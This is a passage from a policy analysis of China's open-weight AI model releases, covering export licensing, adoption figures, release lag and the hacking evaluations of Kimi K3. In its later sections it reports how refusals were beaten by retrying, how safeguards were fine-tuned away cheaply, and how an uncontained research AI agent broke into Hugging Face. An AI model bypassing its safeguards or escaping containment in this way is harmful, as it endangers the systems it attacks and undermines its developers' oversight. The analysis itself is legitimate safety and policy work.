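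Beijing could also use the system to allow open releases until it wants to stop one. The law would class the most capable models as restricted technology, and the automatic licence would be an exception granted by the ministries. They could withdraw it for models that are above a certain size or good at hacking, without setting up a new system. They could also move an entry from the restricted list to the prohibited one. Yuyuan Tantian itself says that the system should let regulators identify and cut off technology transfers that could endanger national security.

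The ministries have also shown that they can act quickly. They imposed the registration duty on the same day they asked for public comments on the catalogue. If a model alarmed them, they could presumably impose a stricter rule just as fast.

It is less clear how they would find out that a model was dangerous. According to the announcement, the main information companies must register covers the parties, destination, use and price, but not test results. Officials also have no time to run their own tests when an export goes out as soon as a company reports it. Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training it, so many research institutes and government departments could do it, but the procedure does not yet require anyone to. Officials would therefore probably have to learn about a dangerous model from its developer or a state laboratory, or by trying the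 version already on sale through an API.

That last possibility may matter most in practice. Moonshot sold access to both K3 and K3.1 Pro before it published their weights, and Z.ai planned to leave about two weeks between the two steps for GLM-5.3. If companies keep to that order, officials have a short time to try a model and tell the company not to publish the weights. They could already do this with a phone call before October, but the new rules give them a legal basis for it and make it riskier for a company to ignore them.

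Outsiders might not notice if Beijing began restricting releases, because a company quietly told to keep its weights private could present this as its own commercial decision. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November, the day after comments on the draft closed. Its cloud business is enough to explain the choice, and nothing suggests that officials intervened, but if they had, it might look the same from abroad. Because refusals may not be visible, a run of successful releases makes the system look more like a formality than it may be.

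For now, the evidence favours the view that licensing is a formality rather than a way for Beijing to stop open releases. Officials could have slowed down K3.1 Pro but did not, and their own draft includes a special concession for open source, which they would be unlikely to add if they were about to end open release. Better evidence that Beijing would use licensing to stop releases would be a delay to a new model after an earlier published one had caused serious harm in China. The final catalogue would also support this view if it dropped the automatic licence for open-source releases or limited it to models below a certain capability level.

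Other countries could not rely on Beijing to stop every model that worried them. The spokesperson spoke of humanity's common security but listed critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems as the targets, and Chinese officials will know far more about weaknesses in China's systems than in other countries'. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would threaten China as much as anyone, because a pandemic would cross borders, but Beijing might accept a model that was good at attacking software used mainly in Europe or America.

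## Does open release buy China influence?

Open release might bring China influence in three ways. People abroad might think better of a country that shares its models (soft power). Chinese designs might become technical standards that others have to follow. Foreign developers might build so much on Chinese models that switching away would be very hard (ecosystem capture). Chinese models are popular, but each claim needs its own evidence: a change in people's opinion of China, a standard with Chinese content, or users who stay even when a better model is available.

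### How widely people use Chinese models

The most quoted figures come from Hugging Face, where most developers get open-weight models. Its March report covers a year of downloads from its site (Hugging Face, 2026). In April the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published a much larger worldwide total, which the state news agency Xinhua repeated in July. Neither outlet explains how the total was calculated.

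Two American companies have looked at what businesses pay for. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, draws on a September survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers. Yue (2026) gives the detailed results in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, tracks its own customers' payments. It published its June data in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and Fortune reported the July data in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

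| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads | 41% | Year to March 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Worldwide downloads of Chinese models, official total | More than 10 billion | Up to April 2026 | CGTN |
| Models derived from Alibaba's Qwen | More than 113,000, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen | March 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Chinese share of tokens on OpenRouter | 53% or more | Week to 22 November 2026 | Calculated from Yicai Global |
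| US businesses paying for platforms that host open models, Chinese or not | 6.1% of those that buy AI | July 2026 | Fortune |
| Chinese open models' share of US business spending on AI models | About 3.6% | September 2026 | Calculated from Yue |
| Chinese share of visits to chatbot websites | 7% at most | August 2025 | Luong |

Even the size of China's lead in downloads depends heavily on which models are counted. Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's complete download logs. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of all downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 per cent. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites figures from the same research that cover only popular new models, which put China at 44.2 per cent and the United States at 27.9 per cent.

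The official total of 10 billion downloads is harder to assess. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face and found 1.15 billion for Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. The official total is nearly nine times the report's Chinese count. It may include downloads from Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or of many smaller models that the report left out, but nobody can check the total without knowing how it was calculated.

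Alibaba's own claims are also higher than outside counts. The company said in August that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months and made over 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). In an August report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, 2.6 times the total for Meta's models.

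Many of these derivatives are repackaged copies. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), they include 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format that makes models easier to run on ordinary computers. Outside programmers made all but 54 of these conversions. This suggests real enthusiasm, but a converted model is hardly a new product. Lambert and Brand exclude such copies and still found that 69 per cent of the new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen models.

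### Downloads, users and customers

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's file. If a programmer sets up a test that fetches a small Qwen model every time she changes her code, and she makes 20 changes a day, she alone adds about 400 downloads a month without paying anything. A bank might add only one download by copying the same model to its own servers for 10,000 employees to use.

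These errors do not cancel out, because automatic requests are skewed towards small models, which are quick to download. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for about 1 per cent. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to the use of huge models such as Kimi K3.

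Ranking the Chinese companies by revenue instead of downloads almost reverses their order. In the first seven months of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had about 2 billion downloads, about 55 times as many as Moonshot's. Yet in Menlo's September survey, Moonshot's Kimi models took 61 per cent of what American businesses spent on open models, DeepSeek 15 per cent, Z.ai's GLM 11 per cent and Qwen only 3 per cent. Developers more often choose Alibaba's models as components, while businesses that pay for an open model mostly want a large and capable one.

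Chinese models took 89 per cent of this spending in all, but the market is small. Open models processed 19 per cent of the tokens in the survey and received only 4 per cent of the money, mainly because they are so cheap. A million tokens cost an average of $0.13 from an open model and about $0.70 from a closed one. At those prices, 19 tokens from open models and 81 from closed ones would split the spending almost exactly as the survey found:

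(19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 per cent

Chinese developers do not even receive all of that, since customers often pay an American company to host the model. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in showing that closed models earn more, but Ramp's data also suggest that they do. In June, 42.4 per cent of the businesses Ramp tracks paid Anthropic and 39.5 per cent paid OpenAI. Of those buying AI, only 5.8 per cent paid for platforms that host open models.

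Chinese models look much stronger on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. In the week to 22 November 2026, the six Chinese models in its top nine handled 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion. But OpenRouter's figures leave out usage through developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. Its customers also like to compare models and prices, so they are probably quicker than most to choose a cheap model.

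Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes businesses giving routine jobs, such as summarising documents, to cheaper models and keeping expensive ones for the hardest problems. A company that does this uses Chinese models a lot but can manage without them, because it already has an account with an American supplier.

### Singapore, Malaysia and South Africa

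Chinese state media mention governments more often than any other adopters of the country's open models. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops models for Southeast Asian languages. It based some earlier versions on Meta's Llama before choosing Alibaba's Qwen3 for its flagship. Qwen3's permissive licence lets AI Singapore keep its copy and train it on local languages whatever Alibaba does next.

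AI Singapore relies on others to improve the models it builds on. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, the programme would need a new starting point for its next version. But it has already switched from Llama to Qwen, and the text it collected in languages such as Thai and Indonesian would be just as useful for training another model. Building on an open model therefore left Singapore less dependent on any one supplier than a closed model would have, though it still needs somebody to keep publishing good open models. Singapore has also signed up to the American-led Pax Silica, so using Qwen has not aligned it with China.

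Malaysia is a less certain case. According to Xinhua, the country announced in 2025 that its "sovereign" AI ecosystem would run on DeepSeek. A deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, had said in May that the project combined DeepSeek's model with Huawei's AI chips. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, so the announcement is poor evidence of what Malaysia went on to use.

Under the plan, running DeepSeek on machines it owned would have made Malaysia more independent, because DeepSeek could not have switched the model off and Malaysia could have replaced it with another. But also filling its data centres with Huawei chips would have tied Malaysia to China for years, because it would have needed Huawei for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of hardware.

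Huawei sells access to DeepSeek through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its own cloud in African markets. For a business in Johannesburg, renting DeepSeek from Huawei is much like using a closed model, because Huawei can raise the price or end the service, and the customer's data passes through Huawei's systems.

An African business that uses DeepSeek through Huawei's cloud could move the same model to another host, because the weights are public. If it has engineers who can manage the move, it could leave more easily than the customer of a closed model. But Meinhardt and colleagues warn that an open model does not remove dependence when a foreign firm runs the cloud, and here the business would depend on Huawei. Huawei could have sold cloud services without DeepSeek, though a popular free model makes them easier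 to sell. It is unclear how many African customers have bought the service.

### Has China shaped any standards?

No international technical standard clearly owes its content to China's open releases. A convincing example would be an official specification for storing, testing or connecting models, if its drafters had copied a Chinese design because so many people already used it. Luong's appendix on China's long effort to make its open technology the industry standard gives only domestic projects and ambitions as examples. The nearest thing to a standard is a framework that China's internet regulator published in September 2025, which covers the risks of open-source models and applies within China.

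Chinese companies have influenced how others build models. DeepSeek's R1 popularized very large mixture-of-experts designs and training a model to reason step by step before it answers. Luong calls both techniques standard among leading models. DeepSeek found a particularly efficient version of mixture-of-experts but did not invent it, and the French company Mistral had already used it in an open model.

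This kind of influence brings respect but little control. Anyone can copy R1's design for free, and no official in Beijing can change the terms, whereas a company that owns patents on part of a mobile phone standard can charge everyone who makes a phone. Developers also mostly run Chinese models with Western tools. They download the models from an American site, use software that Western programmers wrote, and usually run the models on Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's own API accepts requests in the format OpenAI introduced.

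Luong worries more about the future than the present. If most developers start from Chinese models, Chinese companies could decide the data formats and security features that everyone else has to work with. The World AI Cooperation Organization could also turn Chinese practices into shared standards once it is fully operating.

### Soft power

Chinese developers have won a lot of admiration from programmers. DeepSeek is the most followed organisation on Hugging Face and Qwen is the fourth, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. DeepSeek-R1 also became the site's most liked model, a position Meta's Llama used to hold.

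It is much harder to tell whether any of this improves people's opinion of China. A good survey would ask the same people about China before and after they started using a Chinese model, and check whether they knew where the model came from, but evidence of that kind is lacking. General polls are a poor substitute because answers also reflect trade, wars, US behaviour and much else. Many users of an open model also never learn its name, since it runs inside another company's product.

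Governments know better what they are choosing. Chatham House plausibly argues that popular models help China's bid to lead on AI rules, and Malaysia and South Africa are founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. But both already had close ties with China, and the organisation offered members other benefits, including training and a say in the rules. Singapore shows that a government can use a Chinese model without adopting China's political positions.

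In *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, Lim and Wen (2026) describe reporters and delegates from around the world crowding Moonshot's booth at the Shanghai conference in July to learn about Kimi K3. This was a publicity success for China, and it came ten days before Moonshot published the weights. The visitors came to see a model nearly as good as the best American ones, which at the time people could use only through Moonshot's service. The promise of open weights added to the excitement, but some of the prestige came from building a very good model.

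Open models can also carry China's politics abroad. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. The center works for China's main rival, but one would expect this result from companies that have to satisfy Chinese censors.

If a school in Nairobi uses a homework helper built on a Chinese open model, a pupil who asks about Taiwan might get the Chinese government's account without knowing that a Chinese company trained the model. This would be a kind of influence, though it would not improve the pupil's opinion of China. It would also be rare, because most people use these models for programming, translation and office work, where Chinese politics seldom comes up. Studies of how these models answer political questions don't measure whether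 readers believe the answers.

The same bias loses China some goodwill. Luong suggests that businesses may prefer American models for political and security reasons even when Chinese ones are cheaper and nearly as good. Hugging Face sees Western organisations increasingly looking for alternatives to Chinese models. The success of Chinese models is also encouraging competitors, and by August Meta and Nvidia had released new open models of their own.

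### How easily users can switch

Ecosystem capture has the best evidence of the three, because so many developers start from Qwen. The AI Wire reports that even among American open models with more than 100 billion parameters, most of those released in the first half of 2026 were built on Chinese ones. But developers have quickly abandoned popular open models before.

Being the default choice did not give Mistral or Meta a firm hold on developers, since Qwen replaced them so easily. In January 2024, 58 per cent of new derivatives came from European models, mostly Mistral's. Two years later the figure was 4 per cent. Meta's share reached 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the tokens processed by leading open models fell even faster, from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later.

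Switching is easy partly because models do similar jobs in similar ways. A company might train a Qwen model to sort customer complaints, using 20,000 examples hand-labelled by its staff. The examples are the expensive part, and because the company owns them, it can use them to train a Google model, compare the results and replace Qwen within weeks if the Google model does better. Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. American models can also still gain users. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had been downloaded 17 to 20 times as often as was typical for models of their size.

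Those who expect China's influence to last reply that users do not switch as freely as this suggests. A model that works inside a product can stay there for years, even though interest in new models fades within weeks. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2026 dated from 2022, and none was from 2026. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a 10 per cent share of new derivatives despite few new releases. theCUBE Research adds that Qwen comes in enough sizes for a developer to start on a laptop and move up to a large hosted system without switching to another model family.

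This is a good argument for expecting Qwen's use to decline slowly. It is a weaker argument that Qwen gives China power, because a product that still uses a 2022 model no longer needs the model's developer.

Chips and cloud services can give China a stronger hold on foreign users than the models themselves. theCUBE Research argues that open models can shift lock-in to other layers, such as the cloud, the chips and the software that connects a model to them. A company can replace a model in weeks but expects a server to last for years. Hugging Face notes that Chinese developers now release models with explicit support for Chinese chips. If foreign governments bought those chips to run Chinese models, and their engineers learned to write software for them, switching to other chips would become expensive.

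There is little sign so far that open models are leading to large-scale sales of Chinese chips. Most open models still work best on Nvidia's chips, and Malaysia's retreat from its remarks about Huawei suggests that governments are nervous about buying Chinese ones. Open weights make it possible to sell Chinese hardware, but they also let customers run the same model on American machines.

### What Beijing would lose by closing

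How much Beijing would lose by ending open release would depend greatly on which models it closed. If it closed only the largest, Chinese companies would keep most of their downloads and derivatives, which come mainly from small models. Models with more than 70 billion parameters accounted for only 3 per cent of all downloads on Hugging Face in 2026. AI Singapore and most of the programmers who build on Qwen could continue much as before.

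Most of the loss would be in paid use. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM account for 87 per cent of American businesses' spending on open models, much of it on large ones. But that is only about 3.5 per cent of those businesses' total spending on AI models, and Chinese companies could keep some of it by selling API access. They would lose the customers who use Chinese models only because they can run them on their own machines.

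China would also lose some prestige. Chatham House warns that limits on foreign downloads would make Chinese models less appealing and possibly less popular. The damage would be greater if Beijing acted suddenly and without a convincing reason, because it has spent years telling poorer countries that China shares technology while America withholds it. A narrow limit on models that help people break into computer systems would be easier to explain than a general ban.

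China would lose far more by closing the small models as well. Chinese companies would give up their lead among developers, and foreign cloud customers would have less reason to choose Alibaba or Huawei. These losses would be gradual, however. Meta's share of new derivatives took about a year and a half to collapse, and Qwen's might last somewhat longer because developers have built much more on it.

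Beijing would give up little direct power over other countries in either case, because it cannot cut off a model that foreigners have already downloaded. A closed Chinese model would give it more leverage, if it could persuade foreign customers to depend on one.

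## Does Chinese open release defeat restraint by others?

A coalition that withholds a dangerous model gains time only until a holdout publishes an equally capable one. If a Chinese company does so *g* months later, the coalition gains at most *g* months, however long it planned to withhold its own model.

The coalition may gain less than that, for example if spies steal its weights sooner. If it keeps withholding each new generation, the public stays about *g* months behind for as long as Chinese companies keep up. Much therefore depends on how long *g* is, whether the Chinese model matches the withheld model in the dangerous skill, and whether Chinese developers could have built it without Western help.

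### How long the lag is

The number *g* is the release lag. Raschka measures it by counting back from the day a model's weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On the index he uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

Other researchers use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

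| What the tests measure | Release lag | Models or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka |
| General ability, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI |
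| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | After January 2025 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | After January 2025 | *How far behind are open models?* |

Scores on public and private benchmarks probably differ because developers can prepare for a public test. They may deliberately train on similar questions, or the questions may enter the training data by accident. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed something similar in Kimi K3. In *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), he calls its benchmark scores exceptionally strong but says he found the model brittle in use.

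Models are also uneven across skills. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in hacking and mathematics. An average over many skills can therefore be a poor guide to the one skill a coalition worries about. An agreement that tied its limits to the lag would have to specify which test to measure it with.

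The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so an estimate made at one release will be lower than one made just before the next. Estimates can even disagree about the trend. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb used an Artificial Analysis index and found the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap at the release of DeepSeek's R1, a month later.

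All these comparisons count from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. American companies may have had the same capability in private for some time before that, as Raschka notes. A coalition that withheld a model from the day it was built could gain those extra weeks or months as well.

China is only part of the problem. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which had been published two days earlier and was 177 days behind the closed frontier. Without any Chinese open models, the lag between open models and the closed frontier would have been about six months that day instead of about three. A coalition that included the United States would presumably restrain Amazon too, but it would then have to worry about the next country able to train such a model.

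### Kimi K3's hacking abilities

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of two main tests.

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for every stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never reached that stage, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Overall, K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 24 per cent but behind the American models' average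 of 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

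UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it a way in. They tested it on a simulated network that was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and the designers had made sure that a path through it existed. The security company Irregular also tested K3, on Irregular's own machines, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

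A criminal choosing a model in July 2026 would have found the gap smaller than these scores suggest, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Cost was not a major obstacle either. UK AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

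Chinese open models soon became better at building attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could work out which flaw a fix repaired and attack browsers that still had it.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

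Moonshot itself tried to limit the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It left material about cyberattacks out of the model's training because it did not want the open release to extend what freely available models can do. The company announced the curbs amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

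The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Most of its hacking skill probably comes from general programming skill. A model that can follow a large program, run it and work out why it crashes has much of what it needs to attack that program. Moonshot could not remove that ability without making the model worse at the programming its customers want.

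Attackers could also choose DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Moonshot's decision therefore did little to reduce what the public could do, for the same reason that a coalition's restraint does little while a holdout keeps publishing its models.

Leaving material out of training is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. UK AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again, and anyone with the weights can train refusals away. To restore a missing skill, an attacker would have to collect suitable exercises and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on them, which takes expensive hardware and some expertise. Most criminals would find it easier to download V4.1-Flash, but a government could do the retraining.

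It is unclear how much training would recover the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the cuts presumably applied only to that later stage, and the model would still contain whatever K3 had already learned about attacks.

Moonshot's choice shows that a Chinese company will sometimes accept a lower score to reduce misuse, as Z.ai accepted a delay with GLM-5.3. But a company can abandon voluntary restraint when a competitor gets ahead.

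### Whom withholding delays

A delay of a few months is most useful if it holds attackers back while defenders prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model can instead hold defenders back while attackers go ahead. A foreign spy agency may steal the model or copy its abilities by distillation, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait.

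Commey's model compares how quickly two groups obtain an adequate substitute for the withheld model. Let *a* be the rate for sophisticated attackers and *d* the rate for ordinary defenders (λ_S and λ_D in Commey's notation). A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of half a year. The chance that the attackers have a substitute after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*at*)

and the defenders' chance is the same with *d* in place of *a*. Early access counts for more than later access, by a discount rate *ρ*. Under withholding, the attackers' advantage in discounted years of access is

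(1/*ρ*) × [*a*/(*a* + *ρ*) − *d*/(*d* + *ρ*)]

which is positive exactly when *a* is greater than *d*. With Commey's illustrative values of 0.95 for *a*, 0.70 for *d* and 0.35 for *ρ*, the advantage is 0.18 years, or about two months.

Withholding can still be the better policy when this condition holds. Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a free model but would never bother to steal one. Publishing gives them the whole capability at once. If they do enough harm, withholding is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

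Chinese open releases give all three groups another way to obtain a substitute. Commey's model adds together the rates for separate routes. The following example uses invented rates for all other routes of 0.30 a year for sophisticated attackers, 0.05 for defenders and zero for opportunists. It adds 3 a year to each for Chinese releases, which corresponds to an average wait of four months, in line with Epoch's estimate of the lag.

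| Group | Chance of having the capability after six months, without Chinese releases | With Chinese releases |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 14% | 81% |
| Ordinary defenders | 2% | 78% |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0% | 78% |

Chinese open release most weakens the coalition's ability to restrict opportunists. The coalition could have kept the capability from them almost indefinitely, since they have no other way to get it, but with open release most of them have it within six months. Ordinary defenders gain just as much, so sophisticated attackers lose most of their head start. A Western company that withholds its model after such a release therefore provides less protection than before, though it also deprives defenders of less.

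The coalition could use the delay by giving its model early to selected defenders, such as browser makers and power companies. Commey assumes, again for illustration, that they finish their protection at a rate of 2.5 a year, or in just under five months on average. In the example, the chance that a defender finishes before sophisticated attackers have the capability is

2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 0.30) ≈ 89 per cent

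without Chinese releases, and

2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 3.30) ≈ 43 per cent

with them. If the Chinese model always arrived after exactly four months, the chance would be 54 per cent. If defenders worked twice as fast, the 43 per cent would rise to 60. A short lag makes restraint less valuable but far from useless, and the coalition can get more out of it by helping defenders to move quickly.

Commey stresses that the real rates are unknown. Getting a usable model may also take longer than the release lag. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running K3, so a small hospital that can download the weights may still be unable to use them. Commey's model also leaves out events that affect everyone on the same day, as a Chinese release does. This omission does not change the chances for each group in the table, but it affects any estimate of how long attackers have the capability while defenders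 lack it.

### How far the lag depends on Western conduct

The limit of *g* months is based on a fixed lag. But researchers measured that lag while American companies were selling access to most of their best models, and Chinese developers may have needed that access to keep up. If so, a coalition that restrained itself more would also slow Chinese developers.

American officials believe distillation is part of the explanation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best outputs. Anthropic had made similar accusations against Chinese developers in February. The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain why K3 was so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers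 would get few examples of advanced attacks.

The explanation does not account for K3 also being weak at mathematics, a subject Anthropic has no reason to block. Moonshot also had little time to copy Fable, which was open to the public for a total of less than three weeks before K3 appeared. This weakens the accusation about Fable, but Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models over a much longer period.

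Later models suggest that Chinese developers can improve their models' hacking skills without copying answers from Western models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai added exercises that rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and that the skill improved as training went on. Moonshot used reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro, according to its Kimi site. A program can often check whether a model's attempts worked, so developers don't need correct answers from a better model. Distillation may still help at the start, because a model learns little from exercises it always fails.

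A coalition's effect on Chinese developers would depend on what it restricted. If it kept its weights private but still sold API access, a rival could collect the model's answers to train its own. If it admitted only vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, a rival would have far fewer answers to collect. If it did not build the model at all, there would be nothing to copy and no proof that such a model was possible.

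A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose the coalition delays public access to a model by *w* months, and a share *s* of that delay carries over to Chinese developers. The Chinese open model then arrives

*g* + *s* × *w*

months after the coalition could first have offered its own. Take the four-month lag and an invented delay of six months. If Chinese developers are fully independent, *s* is 0 and the open model still arrives after four months. If they depend completely on access to Western models, *s* is 1 and it arrives after ten. The true value is unknown, but the rapid progress of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro suggests that for hacking it is well below 1.

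Controlling chips may give a coalition more influence than controlling API access. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls. If he is right, stricter enforcement would slow K3's successors. But Washington's decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China would tend to shorten the lag. Commey adds that chip controls can slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

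Withholding research would be a less effective restraint, because Chinese developers already have the papers behind today's models and add methods of their own. Moonshot claims that K3's new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same amount of computing. Western companies could keep more of their future discoveries secret, but Western universities and smaller firms would lose access to them too.

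### The argument that restriction reduces safety

Some critics think restraint could do harm even if it delayed open models. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who lose access to a model still want to use AI, and that without a supervised alternative they will use it secretly, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. This would move the risk to where regulators can see less of it.

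Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is most persuasive about countries with little computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. If a coalition restricted even small open models, a ministry elsewhere would have to send its data abroad or find an unofficial copy. A limit on only the largest models would affect such a ministry much less, since few could run K3 anyway.

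The evidence that restrictions drive people underground is less direct. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Anyone could open those tools in a browser, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do if nobody had published a dangerous model. Gomes also mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. But the smugglers could buy the chips, whereas withheld weights would reach the black market only if someone stole them.

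A Western restriction may send users beyond the reach of Western regulators because they can currently switch to Chinese open models. If China accepted the same limit, users would have few alternatives. Gomes's argument is therefore much weaker against a limit that includes China.

Gomes also describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own retraining service to remove the safeguards from one of its closed models, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. So keeping weights private does not by itself protect a model's safeguards. But OpenAI can check the examples customers send and close their accounts, while a developer that has published its weights can do neither.

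A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence that restriction can hurt defenders. Commey reports that an AI agent got into the company's systems, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. If a coalition had kept every capable model private, Hugging Face might not have been able to do this. Commey suggests instead giving trusted responders a private copy of a model or emergency access to a commercial one, neither of which requires publishing the weights.

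The same incident showed that withholding a model's weights does not help if the developer fails to contain the model. OpenAI later attributed the incident mainly to one of its own research models, which it had never released and had been testing with reduced safeguards.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs to see which policy did best. Strict control did best in 18.3 per cent of them. It did best in 38.2 per cent of the combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the highest quarter of its range, and in 2.5 per cent where misuse was in the lowest quarter. These figures depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they fit the common-sense view that restriction may be a good policy for a model that can shut down a hospital, though it is a bad one for a translation model.

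Gomes would let weights circulate and put the controls in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gomes recognises the problem that older chips without these features would remain in use for years. Chinese developers are also adapting their models to Chinese chips, so the scheme would have a large gap unless China's chipmakers took part. It would therefore need Beijing's cooperation, just as a limit on release would.

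## Would Beijing trade openness for concessions?

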